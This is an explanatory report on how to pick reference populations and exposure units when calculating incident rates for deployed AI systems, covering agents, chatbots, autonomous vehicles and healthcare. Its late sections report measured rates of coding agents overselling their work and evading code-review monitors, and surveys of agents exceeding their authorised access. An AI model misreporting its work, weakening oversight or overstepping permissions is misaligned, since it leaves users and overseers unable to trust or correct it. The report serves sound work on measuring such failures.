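# Choosing the reference population for incident rates of deployed AI systems

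## What an incident rate is and why it depends on the population

An incident rate measures how often a deployed AI system goes wrong. It is the number of incidents divided by the exposure in which they could have occurred, so 200 incidents in 1,000,000 sessions give a rate of 0.02%. Developers, regulators and forecasters need such rates to estimate how many incidents to expect in the next period of use, or to judge whether a new version is safer than the old one.

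The hard part of calculating an incident rate is choosing what to divide by. The same system can have one rate over all its use, a much higher rate over the part that a monitor flagged as suspicious, and a still higher rate over the part that resembles earlier problems. This is a case of what philosophers call the reference class problem, which is much older than AI.

### Incidents and exposure

In this report, an incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes, or nearly causes, a harm or violation that someone has defined in advance. A team that writes its definition after reading the logs will tend to fit it to what they contain, and then can't compare one month's count with the next. If an AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser) deletes a customer's database without permission, most definitions would cover the event. If the agent issues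 the same command and the database rejects it, the event is a near miss, and whether it counts depends on the definition.

The definition must also specify what counts as *one* incident, because this determines the numerator of the rate. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, so counting reports would give more than four times as many events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between entries and cases in the same database. It looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The two matching entries for 2024 represented two cases, but the 12 for 2025 represented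 between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries describe one person while others are composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) deals with this by fixing the unit at the start. The registry catalogues disclosed failures of AI agents and other autonomous systems, and it counts registry records, not articles, victims, code repositories or downloads. It also names its groups of records before reporting results for them. The full catalogue has 487 records. In 380 of them the agent itself acted, 441 concern generative systems, and 336 meet both conditions. Claims about what agents do rest on the 336, and the other groups show how the results change when either condition is dropped. This is good practice, but all four numbers count things that went wrong, and none measures exposure. If the 336 became 400 next year while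 the use of agents doubled, agents would have become safer per use, assuming people reported failures just as readily in both years.

Exposure means the opportunities for an incident to occur, counted in a stated unit such as messages, sessions, user-weeks or miles. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count from any source depends on at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely the system is used, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. Someone who asks whether a system is dangerous usually wants to know the last of these.

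Automated driving has the longest public record of this problem. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road-safety agency, and the resulting counts are useful for spotting problems. But Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so the counts can't rank companies by safety. Dividing by miles only partly solves this. California collected both mileage and "disengagements" (occasions when a test vehicle dropped out of automated mode), but the number of disengagements per mile still reflected each company's choice of routes, vehicles and testing strategies. A study of 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles compared the crashes with a benchmark for human drivers, but Lin and colleagues note that the comparison holds only as far as the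 benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the cars drove. They conclude that exposure is part of the question, not a correction to make afterwards. That seems right, and it is a stronger claim than the usual advice to "normalise" the count, because it implies that two people who normalise differently are asking different questions.

Exposure data are often unpublished, so analysts have to use a proxy. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses California's records of autonomous miles for vehicles. For deepfakes, it estimates the tools in use from the stars that programmers give the main open-source projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and gives older stars less weight. Miles are a fairly close proxy for opportunities for a crash, but stars are a much less close proxy for opportunities for a harmful fake because they measure programmers' interest, and a rate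 per star has the same limitation.

### One fleet, three rates

The *reference population* is the set of cases whose exposure forms the denominator of the rate; philosophers call it the reference class. The *target population* is the set of future deployments the forecast is meant to cover. The two are easy to confuse because published rates usually give the reference population only in small print and omit the target population.

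Suppose that a company runs an AI agent for 1,000,000 sessions. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, from the first instruction to the last output. Exactly 200 of the sessions contain an incident, one each. Because the example is invented, we know that 200 is the true number of incidents. A real operator would know only the number that someone noticed.

There are three obvious candidates for the reference population. The first is all sessions. The second is the flagged sessions, which a monitor, a classifier or a person has marked as possibly containing an incident. There are 10,000 flagged sessions, and they contain 150 of the incidents. The third is the similar sessions, which someone selected because they share stated features with past incidents. For example, the agent could write to a live database and the user had asked it to tidy something up. There are 2,000 similar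 sessions, and they contain 60 incidents.

| Reference population | Sessions | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| Flagged sessions | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Similar sessions | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

All three rates are correct. None is a rough version of another, and more data would not make them converge. They also fit together exactly. The 990,000 sessions without a flag hold the other 50 incidents, a rate of about 0.005%, and if one weights the two rates by the share of sessions behind each, the overall figure comes back:

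0.01 × 1.5% + 0.99 × 0.005% ≈ 0.02%

So an engineer who quotes 1.5% and a manager who quotes 0.02% don't disagree about anything that happened in the fleet.

Errors arise when someone applies a rate to a population other than the one it was measured on. Suppose an investigation team studies the similar sessions and reports "an incident rate of 3%", and a planner uses that figure to estimate the total for the fleet. The planner gets 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 incidents, but the actual total is 200.

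The opposite mistake is just as easy. A second planner uses the fleet-wide rate to estimate how many incidents to expect among the 2,000 similar sessions. The result is 0.0002 × 2,000 = 0.4 incidents, but the actual number is 60. Based on the estimate of 0.4, a company might reasonably decide that nobody needs to watch those sessions.

Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of 150, since 3% is 150 times 0.02%. But I suspect most readers would notice the error in the first sooner than in the second.

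A forecast of 30,000 incidents conflicts with everything else the company knows about its fleet. A forecast of 0.4 is not alarming, and it seems better supported because it rests on a million sessions. But those sessions come from a different population, so the large sample does not make the forecast reliable.

### The reference class problem

Choosing among the three rates is not hard when the target is clear, such as all of next month's sessions in the same mix. It gets harder for a single session or a new deployment that belongs to several populations at once.

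In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn observed that any individual has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He gave the example of John Smith, a man aged thirty who lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year; of residents in India, 90 in 100; and of men with cancer, 20 in 100. Smith belongs to all three classes, and examining him more closely gives no logical reason to prefer one. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named this the reference class problem. He wrote that finding the probability of an individual future event requires first placing it in a reference class, and that different classes will yield different probabilities.

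Venn distinguished a mild and a severe form of the problem. It is mild when the classes nest inside each other, as men do inside vertebrates and vertebrates inside animals. The narrower class resembles the case more closely, so one can keep narrowing until there are no statistics for a narrower class. Statisticians have proposed several rules for where to stop. The problem is severe when the classes only partly overlap. Venn supposed that nine in ten Englishmen are the worse for living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives, people with tuberculosis, are the better for it. A consumptive Englishman could not decide from these figures whether to go, because both can be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen die there or nearly all recover.

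The invented fleet contains both forms. The similar sessions are a subset of the whole fleet, while the flagged and similar sessions partly overlap. The incident rate is 1.5% for flagged sessions and 3% for similar ones, but sessions that are both may have a different rate. The flagged sessions hold 150 incidents and the similar sessions 60, which makes 210. The fleet has only 200, so at least 10 incidents must be in the overlap. At most 60 can be, because the similar sessions hold only 60. If the overlap contained 500 sessions, its rate could be anything from 2% to 12%, so 1.5% would be impossible and 3% would be one possibility among many. Finding the true rate requires counting the incidents in the overlap.

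Data can rule out many reference classes by showing which features the incident rate varies with, but it can't narrow the choice to one. If the rate varies with database access and not with the hour of the day, the analyst can ignore the hour. But each further relevant feature splits the sessions again, and the analyst soon reaches groups of a dozen sessions with no incidents. The analyst therefore has to judge how much similarity to give up to get more cases, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

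Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a difficulty specific to frequentism, the theory that identifies probability with relative frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival theories have their own versions of it, including theories on which a probability is a degree of belief. In his view, the theories that avoid the problem say too little about why probabilities should guide decisions. By his argument, someone who reports a "judgement" of the risk instead of computing frequencies has still classified the case somehow.

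Hájek then divided the problem in two. There is a metaphysical question, about what the probability of the event really is, and an epistemological one, about which probability a person should rely on. He thought that the metaphysical question dissolves. Textbooks usually begin with the plain probability of an event, P(A), and define the conditional probability of A given B from it:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

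Hájek reversed the order and took conditional probability as basic. On this view, a probability always requires both an event and a condition. In the fleet, P(incident | any session) = 0.0002, P(incident | flagged session) = 0.015 and P(incident | similar session) = 0.03, and there is no unconditional probability of an incident that one of the three gets right. "The incident rate is 3%" is therefore incomplete, just as "Anna is taller" is incomplete until the speaker says whom she is taller than. The statement is true of similar sessions but false of all sessions, where the rate is 0.02%.

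This removes the apparent conflict between the three rates, but it does not tell the planner which one to use, and Hájek conceded that this epistemological question remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts his point and locates the real difficulty of individual cases in that question. It makes little difference whether we regard the number as a tendency in the world or as a degree of belief, because either way we need to know which objective facts should constrain it.

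Forecasters of incidents are somewhat better placed than Venn's doctor, because they rarely have to predict the outcome of one session. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once mitigates the problem, and that purely statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, though they cannot solve it for an individual. The overlap in the fleet helps show why. If two forecasters assign 1.5% and 3% to a single session, either outcome is consistent with both forecasts. Over 500 such sessions, they predict 7.5 and 15 incidents, and the actual count can be evidence against one or both forecasts. This check requires someone to count the incidents, which is not possible before a deployment starts.

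### Two biases in the choice

Since the data leave room for choice, habits of judgement can fill it without anyone noticing. Psychologists have studied two that matter here.

The *base rate* of an event is its frequency in a population, before considering evidence about a particular case. *Base-rate neglect* means giving the base rate too little weight when such evidence is available. In the fleet, only 1 session in 5,000 contains an incident, and only 1.5% of the sessions flagged by the monitor do. A reviewer who neglects the base rate may conclude that a flagged session probably contains an incident.

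The *availability effect* means judging an event more probable because examples of it come to mind easily. Investigators who have spent weeks reconstructing the 60 incidents among the similar sessions can recall them in detail, but nobody remembers the 999,800 sessions without an incident. The 3% may then seem to describe the agent in general.

Both habits raise the forecast for this fleet towards the 30,000. The planner who expected 0.4 incidents among the similar sessions made a different mistake, giving the broad rate too much weight. Heeding a warning against base-rate neglect would have made that mistake more likely.

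## Stating the question and the unit of exposure

Both planners in the hypothetical fleet chose a correct rate before working out which sessions they were asking about. Starting with the decision the rate will inform is safer, because different decisions need different populations.

To decide how many people to hire, the manager of the invented fleet's review team mainly needs the number of flagged sessions. Reading 10,000 of them at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, whether they contain 150 incidents or none. She needs the incident rate only to estimate how many full investigations will follow. OpenAI has a team of this kind. When the company detects users planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small group of reviewers, who can ban accounts.

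A release manager deciding whether a new version of the agent should replace the old one needs each version's incident rate over the same mix of sessions. Flagged sessions are a poor basis for this comparison because a new version may change which sessions the monitor flags. If the monitor flagged 5,000 sessions instead of 10,000, and these held 100 incidents instead of 150, the rate over flagged sessions would rise from 1.5% to 2%, even if the whole fleet had fewer incidents than before.

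An insurer pricing a policy for one of the company's customers needs to estimate the chance that the customer will have an incident during the policy year, and the likely cost. An insurer that can't estimate these has a reason to exclude the risk. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for approval to limit their exposure to AI-related claims.

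### The SORT form

Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form for such questions called SORT, after its four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The template is "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" They modelled it on PICO, which doctors use to frame clinical questions.

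The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure, while the risk event defines the numerator. Filling in the form therefore fixes both halves of the rate before anyone has looked at the data. For the three decisions about the fleet, it might look like this:

| Decision | Subject | Opportunity | Risk event | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing the review team | Agent sessions | The monitor flags them | The session contains an incident | Month |
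| Releasing a new version | Agent sessions in the expected mix of use | The new version handles them | The session contains an incident | First three months |
| Pricing insurance | Customer firms | They run the agent | The firm has at least one incident that leads to a claim | Policy year |

The same harm can raise several valid questions. SORT does not determine which one to use, but it requires the analyst to state the choice. Mengesha and colleagues also suggest a check for questions that are too narrow. For example, few database entries will fully match a question about teenage suicides in which a chatbot assisted, but many will match in part, because the person was an adult or survived. When partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, they recommend considering a broader question. Broadening the question makes counting easier, but it gives anyone making a decision about teenagers an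 answer about a different population.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their fullest example is the self-harm question for which the AI Incident Database gave uneven counts. The exposure is conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found no source that publishes how many of these conversations take place each year, or how many include a harmful response, so they calculated both numbers from component figures.

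Mengesha and colleagues began with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They took the US share, about 18%, and scaled it up to cover other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so they applied that percentage throughout and added up the months. They then multiplied each month's total by the share of undesired responses from ChatGPT's default model, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

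| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Rate | 60% | 33% |

The count of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate nearly halved. A crisis service planning for the number of people affected would need the count, and someone asking whether chatbots had become safer per use, the rate. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure "mitigating".

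### How far to trust the 60% and the 33%

The 60% is an input to this calculation. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the exposure by an assumed share of undesired responses, so dividing by the exposure returns that share. For 2025, the result is 33%, the average of 60%, 20% and 8% weighted by the number of users in each month. Both rates would be unchanged if every month had half as many users.

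Their estimate of uncertainty does not account for this. Their simulation draws the harm and the exposure for each year independently, allowing a factor of 2 either way for harm and 1.5 for exposure. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" (exposure and harm per exposure both rising) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". But an error in the number of users would change harm and exposure together and cancel out of the rate. Almost all the uncertainty about the rate comes from the assumed shares of undesired responses.

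Those shares come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm that it chose because they were likely to elicit bad responses. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of them, and the October version in 91%. OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. In notes on its next model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI described such tests as closer to a "worst case" and said they typically use very long conversations in which earlier turns already contain bad answers from past models.

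Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless applied the shares to every relevant conversation, so their estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations for 2024 is probably much too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the figure would be 240,000. The failure rates also depend on the test. When OpenAI used another set of difficult conversations to score how the same two versions of GPT-5 responded to users' stated intent to harm themselves, the failure rates were 12.6% and 6.7%, compared with 23% and 9% on the test above. OpenAI also counts any response that does not fully comply with its guidelines as a failure, which is a wider category than the risk event of encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

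There is better evidence for the fall in the rate than for its level, at least from August 2025. Undesired responses dropped by 61% on the test, and OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real use. However, most of the fall from 60% to 33% comes from the earlier switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, for which OpenAI gave no estimate from real use. Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be a drop of 87%. Applying the clinicians' 52% to the starting rate of 60% gives a rate of about 29% for the last months of 2025 and about 41% for the year, which is still an improvement but a smaller one.

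The question is about conversations, but the 0.15% is a share of the people active in a given week. Someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once, and someone whose single conversation runs over three weeks can count three times. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their 12 million "conversations" are user-weeks, which could belong to 12 million people who were each in crisis for one week, or to as few as 365,000 people (the number in the busiest week) if the same people kept returning. A helpline would want to know which, because one long-term user needs a different kind of help from 30 people in a brief crisis.

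A calendar year is also a long period for a rate that changed this quickly. On Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, and with steady growth in users, there were about 150,000 harmful user-weeks in each week of July 2025, but only about 29,000 in each week of December. The annual count rose from 2024 to 2025, even though the weekly count fell by four-fifths between July and December 2025. If the number of users stayed at its December level, a forecast for 2026 would be 6.3 million harmful user-weeks using the 33% figure for all of 2025, but 1.5 million using the 8% figure for the last quarter. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

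### What changes for teenagers and companion apps

Teenagers account for most of the high-profile suicides in which people allege that a chatbot played a part. If the estimate covered only US teenagers instead of all US users, almost every number in it would need replacing. The 0.15% describes all ChatGPT users. In a 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 12% of US teenagers said they used AI companions, systems designed for personal conversation, for emotional support. Seeking emotional support is much broader than discussing suicide, but the survey suggests that the share of teenage users who discuss suicide could be well above 0.15%.

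Published usage data are of little help here. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about a million messages, but they left out users who gave their age as under 18 and everyone who had not logged in. Those exclusions make sense for a study of adult consumers, but they remove the population needed to answer a question about teenagers.

Companion apps would change the rate as well as the exposure. Character.AI, the largest platform for talking to invented characters, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues describe such platforms as popular with teenagers and designed to validate what users think instead of challenging it. There is no reason to expect an update to ChatGPT's default model to improve them. If 1 million of the 12 million user-weeks in 2025 took place on companion apps, and the rate there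 stayed at 60% all year, the other 11 million would need a rate of about 31% to produce the same overall 33%. The overall rate could therefore improve greatly without any improvement for one group of users, perhaps the most vulnerable.

### Miles, patients and messages

Changing the unit of exposure can change a rate by a factor of hundreds, even when the subjects and incidents stay the same. Santoro regards autonomous vehicles as the one AI domain where the denominator is largely not a problem, because companies and regulators can observe the miles driven.

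Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US autonomous vehicles had 9.4 reportable crashes per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The crash counts, 537 and 1,021, came from the federal regulator, but they estimated the 2025 mileage from totals that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced on social media. They scaled up these totals using two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. Using the share of crash reports assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as the other operators, but crashes per mile are what the calculation is meant to measure. The share of miles alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and the share of crash reports alone about 7.5, so the rate falls from 2024 in both cases but by very different amounts.

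The unit is harder to choose in healthcare. Santoro describes three candidates. One is the model output, which is any prediction, risk score or warning that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. Another is the assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is the patient encounter, which is any visit or stay during which an AI system was active.

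Imagine a hospital with 1,000 encounters, each involving 5 assisted decisions and 300 model outputs, and 10 harmful events in total.

| Unit of exposure | Number | Rate for 10 harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounter | 1,000 | 1% |
| Assisted decision | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Model output | 300,000 | about 0.003% |

A patient deciding whether to go to this hospital would want the 1% rate, while a hospital deciding whether clinicians should follow the system's recommendations would want the 0.2% rate. A vendor could halve the rate per output by making the software produce twice as many background scores, with no change for any patient. Santoro points out that each unit also implies a different view of who is responsible.

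The assisted decision seems the best of the three units for most purposes, because it is the point at which the system can affect care. Most electronic health records do not yet log these decisions. Even if they did, the rate could not show that the AI caused the harm. Santoro notes that showing this would require a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

OpenAI's 2025 chatbot figures use both users and messages as units. Besides the 0.15% of weekly users, OpenAI reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Chatterji and colleagues reported 700 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages in July 2025. At those volumes, the percentages amount to about 1 million people and 9 million messages a week. Someone planning support for users would start from the number of people, while someone estimating the load on a system that checks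 each message would start from the number of messages.

We can't convert one percentage exactly into the other, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure does not. Messages are also a poor unit for measuring a danger that develops gradually. In its work on recognising context, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A series of messages may therefore be alarming as a whole even though no single message would be counted.

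### The chance of at least one incident

Once the question has a unit, forecasting the number of incidents takes one multiplication:

expected count = rate × exposure

A firm that runs 5,000 sessions a year with the invented agent, at 0.02% per session, should expect 0.0002 × 5,000 = 1 incident a year. This is an average, and in some years the firm will have none. An insurer or a board often wants to know the chance of having any incident at all. If *p* is the rate per session, each session passes without an incident with probability 1 − *p*. If the *n* sessions are independent, all of them pass without one with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one incident is therefore:

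P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For this firm, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 sessions is 1 − 0.9998^5,000, or about 63%. With the same agent and the same incident rate per session, a firm with 500 sessions would have a chance of about 10%, and a firm with 50,000 would be almost certain to have an incident.

Real sessions are seldom independent. The same faulty permission can cause an incident every time someone runs a certain task, so incidents tend to cluster. Suppose they always come in bursts of five. The firm with 5,000 sessions still averages 1 incident a year, but that is only 0.2 bursts, so its chance of at least one incident falls to about 18%. Differences between firms can also reduce the share of firms that have an incident. If one firm in ten has all the incidents, because only those firms let the agent write to live databases, about 10% of firms have an incident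 in a given year, and each of them has about ten.

The insurer expects the same number of claims in all of these cases, but its risk differs. Many customers make one or two claims when sessions are independent, while with clustering most make none and a few make many. With clustering, the insurer may therefore need larger reserves and has more reason to ask about database access before setting a price.

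OpenAI's two percentages give a rough idea of how strong clustering can be. The average user sent about 26 messages a week. If 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts and these were spread at random, about 1.3% of users would send at least one in a week. The reported share of users is 0.15%, between an eighth and a ninth of that. The narrower definition for users must explain part of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because a person in crisis is likely to send several such messages.

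### Reading surveys of firms

The formula helps to interpret a statistic that became common in 2026, the percentage of firms that have had trouble with an AI agent. This percentage can be high even when incidents are rare, if each firm runs many sessions. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, 65% of respondents to a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. The agent in the invented fleet completes 99.98% of its sessions without an incident. Suppose that the fleet's 1,000,000 sessions belong to 200 customer firms with 5,000 sessions each. If sessions are independent, about 126 of those firms, or 63%, will have at least one incident in the year, which is close to the percentage in the EMA survey.

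This does not show that real agents are as reliable as the invented one. A figure of 65% fits very different rates, depending on how much each firm uses its agents:

| Sessions per firm | Rate per session at which 65% of firms have at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% |
| 5,000 | about 0.02% |
| 100,000 | about 0.001% |

These rates assume independent sessions and equal use. Clustering would make the true rates higher, because more incidents would fall on the same firms. Santoro makes a related point about hiring. Nearly all of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, and those decisions create the opportunities for harm.

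The EMA survey also defines a risk event broadly. Its 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss. This report counts near misses as incidents, but the 29% is more relevant to a reader who is worried about losses. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* misreported that figure as 29.2% of the companies whose agents had gone out of scope, rather than of all respondents. That would mean only 19% of respondents had suffered an impact.

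EMA prepared the research for Cequence, which sells security products for AI agents. Cequence says the 202 respondents were IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were "deploying or evaluating" agents. A firm that is only evaluating an agent may have run very few sessions. Even a random sample of 202 would give the 65% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and technology leaders who agree to answer a survey about agents are unlikely to be a random sample.

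A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also arrived at 65%, but for different events (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The alliance asked about "AI agent-related incidents" in the previous 12 months, and none of the respondents who had one reported zero material impact. In the EMA survey, more than half of the 65% were near misses. The alliance's survey had 418 responses, and Token Security, another seller of security for agents, financed it and helped write the questions.

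Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) takes its headline figure of 53% from a survey with 445 responses, financed by the security company Zenity. A separate Cloud Security Alliance article explains that these 53% said their agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8% said this never happens, and the remaining 39% must have given some other answer, such as a higher frequency or "don't know". Zenity's chief executive nevertheless said that violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which raises the figure from 53% to 92% by counting everyone who did not answer "never".

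These figures could be accurate despite the sponsors' interest, and an insurer who sells one policy per firm may find them a useful starting point. But a review manager can't use them to estimate how many sessions to expect, and a release manager can't use them to judge whether a new version is safer. Asking each firm how many sessions its agents ran would help with both, but many firms could not answer. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 47% of EMA's respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents.

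## Estimating the rate over all deployments

The first step in estimating a rate over all deployments is to list the traffic, which a firm can't do without an inventory of its agents. The analyst then draws sessions from the list at random, labels each one as containing an incident or not, and divides the number of sessions with incidents by the number drawn. Random sampling doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate the rate, and the sample can include incidents that nobody noticed at the time, which incident databases miss.

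The list used for sampling often has gaps. It may leave out customers who keep their own logs, or sessions that crashed before the system saved anything, and the rate then covers only the sessions on the list. The sampling must also match the unit of exposure. An analyst who picks 1,000 users and reads one session from each gives a person with 2 sessions as much weight as a person with 2,000, so the result is an average over users, not a rate per session. Reviewers should label the sessions without knowing which ones the monitor flagged, because they would examine flagged sessions more closely.

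### How many sessions to read

At the invented fleet's rate of 0.02%, small samples are nearly useless. About 82% of random samples of 1,000 sessions would contain no incident at all. The formula for the chance of at least one incident gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of seeing one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000

Observing at least one incident is much easier than estimating the rate accurately. A sample of 15,000 contains 3 incidents on average, but about nine in ten such samples contain between 1 and 6, so their estimates of the rate range from 0.007% to 0.04%.

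For rare, independent incidents, a count of *k* typically varies by about the square root of *k*. The 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the rate, is therefore about 1.96/√k. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 incidents, and at an incident rate of 0.02% the analyst must label about 480,000 sessions to find that many. Halving the margin to 10% would take four times as many sessions, about 1.9 million, which is more than the fleet has.

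If the manager only wants to know how many incidents occurred in last period's million sessions, a sample of about 325,000 is enough, because it covers about a third of the sessions and only the rest must be estimated. That sample is too small for a forecaster, who needs the underlying rate. Even finding all 200 incidents would leave a margin of error of about 14% on that rate, since the same agent doing the same work could easily have had 180 or 220.

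Labelling 480,000 sessions by hand at 15 minutes each would take 120,000 hours, or more than a year's work for 60 people. Large studies therefore use another AI model for most of the labelling, which introduces errors of its own.

### When the sample contains no incidents

A sample without incidents gives an estimate of zero, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The useful figure is the highest rate that remains plausible. The 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which the chance that *n* independent sessions all pass without an incident falls to 5%:

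(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A pilot of 3,000 sessions without an incident is consistent with any rate up to about 0.1%, five times the fleet's rate. The figure of 15,000 sessions above comes from solving the same equation for *n* instead of *p*.

The rule works well even for small samples. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested how often a fault detector raised a false alarm in a simulated system. It raised none for 20 components, for which the exact upper limit on the false alarm rate was 13.9% and the rule gives 15%. In a finer breakdown, it raised none for 54 units, for which the exact limit was 5.4% and the rule gives 5.6%.

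Zhu and Chang simulated 3,456,000 episodes but based the main limit on 20 components, because episodes that share a component are not independent. Similarly, if a pilot's 3,000 sessions all come from one customer, they may show that the agent works well for that customer, but they are close to a single observation about customers in general.

For severe harms, the rule requires a lot of exposure. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Lin and colleagues likewise estimate that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

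### Coding agents at Transluce and elsewhere

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published rates for two kinds of misconduct by coding agents, based on 8,600 real sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) defined "overselling" as overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, and "monitor evasion" as weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

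| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The 0.0% is rounded, so it represents either no cases or one. If there were none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.08%. This is still four times the invented fleet's rate but far below 1.9%, and chance alone can't explain the gap between the two collections.

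Neither collection represents all coding sessions. Transluce is a single organisation that studies misbehaving agents, and its staff may write clearer instructions than most users. SWE-chat covers many more users, but it is public, so it presumably omits firms that keep their code private. It also reflects particular models. Almost 80% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce checked for monitor evasion used Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. Zhang warns against comparing the models' rates, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

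A few users can also account for much of the count. The 1.9% rate implies about 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, and a chart in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows that 41 of them came from one person's sessions. No other user in the chart had more than 6. Removing those 41 cases but still counting that person's sessions in the denominator would lower the rate to about 1.1%. If all sessions were independent, the margin of error would put the rate between about 1.6% and 2.3%. The real uncertainty is wider, because another sample of users could have missed this person or included two others like them.

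Zhang suggests that this user had so many cases because their sessions contained explicit rules for code review. Many coding sessions require no review, so the agent has none to evade. Sessions with a check in place would be a better unit of exposure for this behaviour. If a third of the SWE-chat sessions had one, the rate among them would be 5.7%. If an organisation introduced review rules everywhere, its rate per session could rise even if its agents were no more likely to break any given rule.

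The post's summary describes 8,600 sessions, but its rate of "around 2%" for each behaviour is for SWE-chat alone. Over both collections, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour, and this depends on how many sessions came from each source. The 2% rate is a reasonable starting point for work resembling SWE-chat done by models of the same generation, but there is no good basis for applying it to coding agents in general.

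### What an automated judge adds to the error

Two error rates determine how far an automated judge distorts the result. Its recall is the share of real incidents that it catches, and its specificity is the share of incident-free sessions that it correctly leaves unmarked. If *p* is the true rate, the judge will report:

reported rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity labels every session in the invented fleet. It flags 180 of the 200 sessions with incidents, but also about 1,000 of the 999,800 without one, so the reported rate is 0.118%, about six times the true rate. Labelling more sessions would not help, because the judge would make errors at the same rate.

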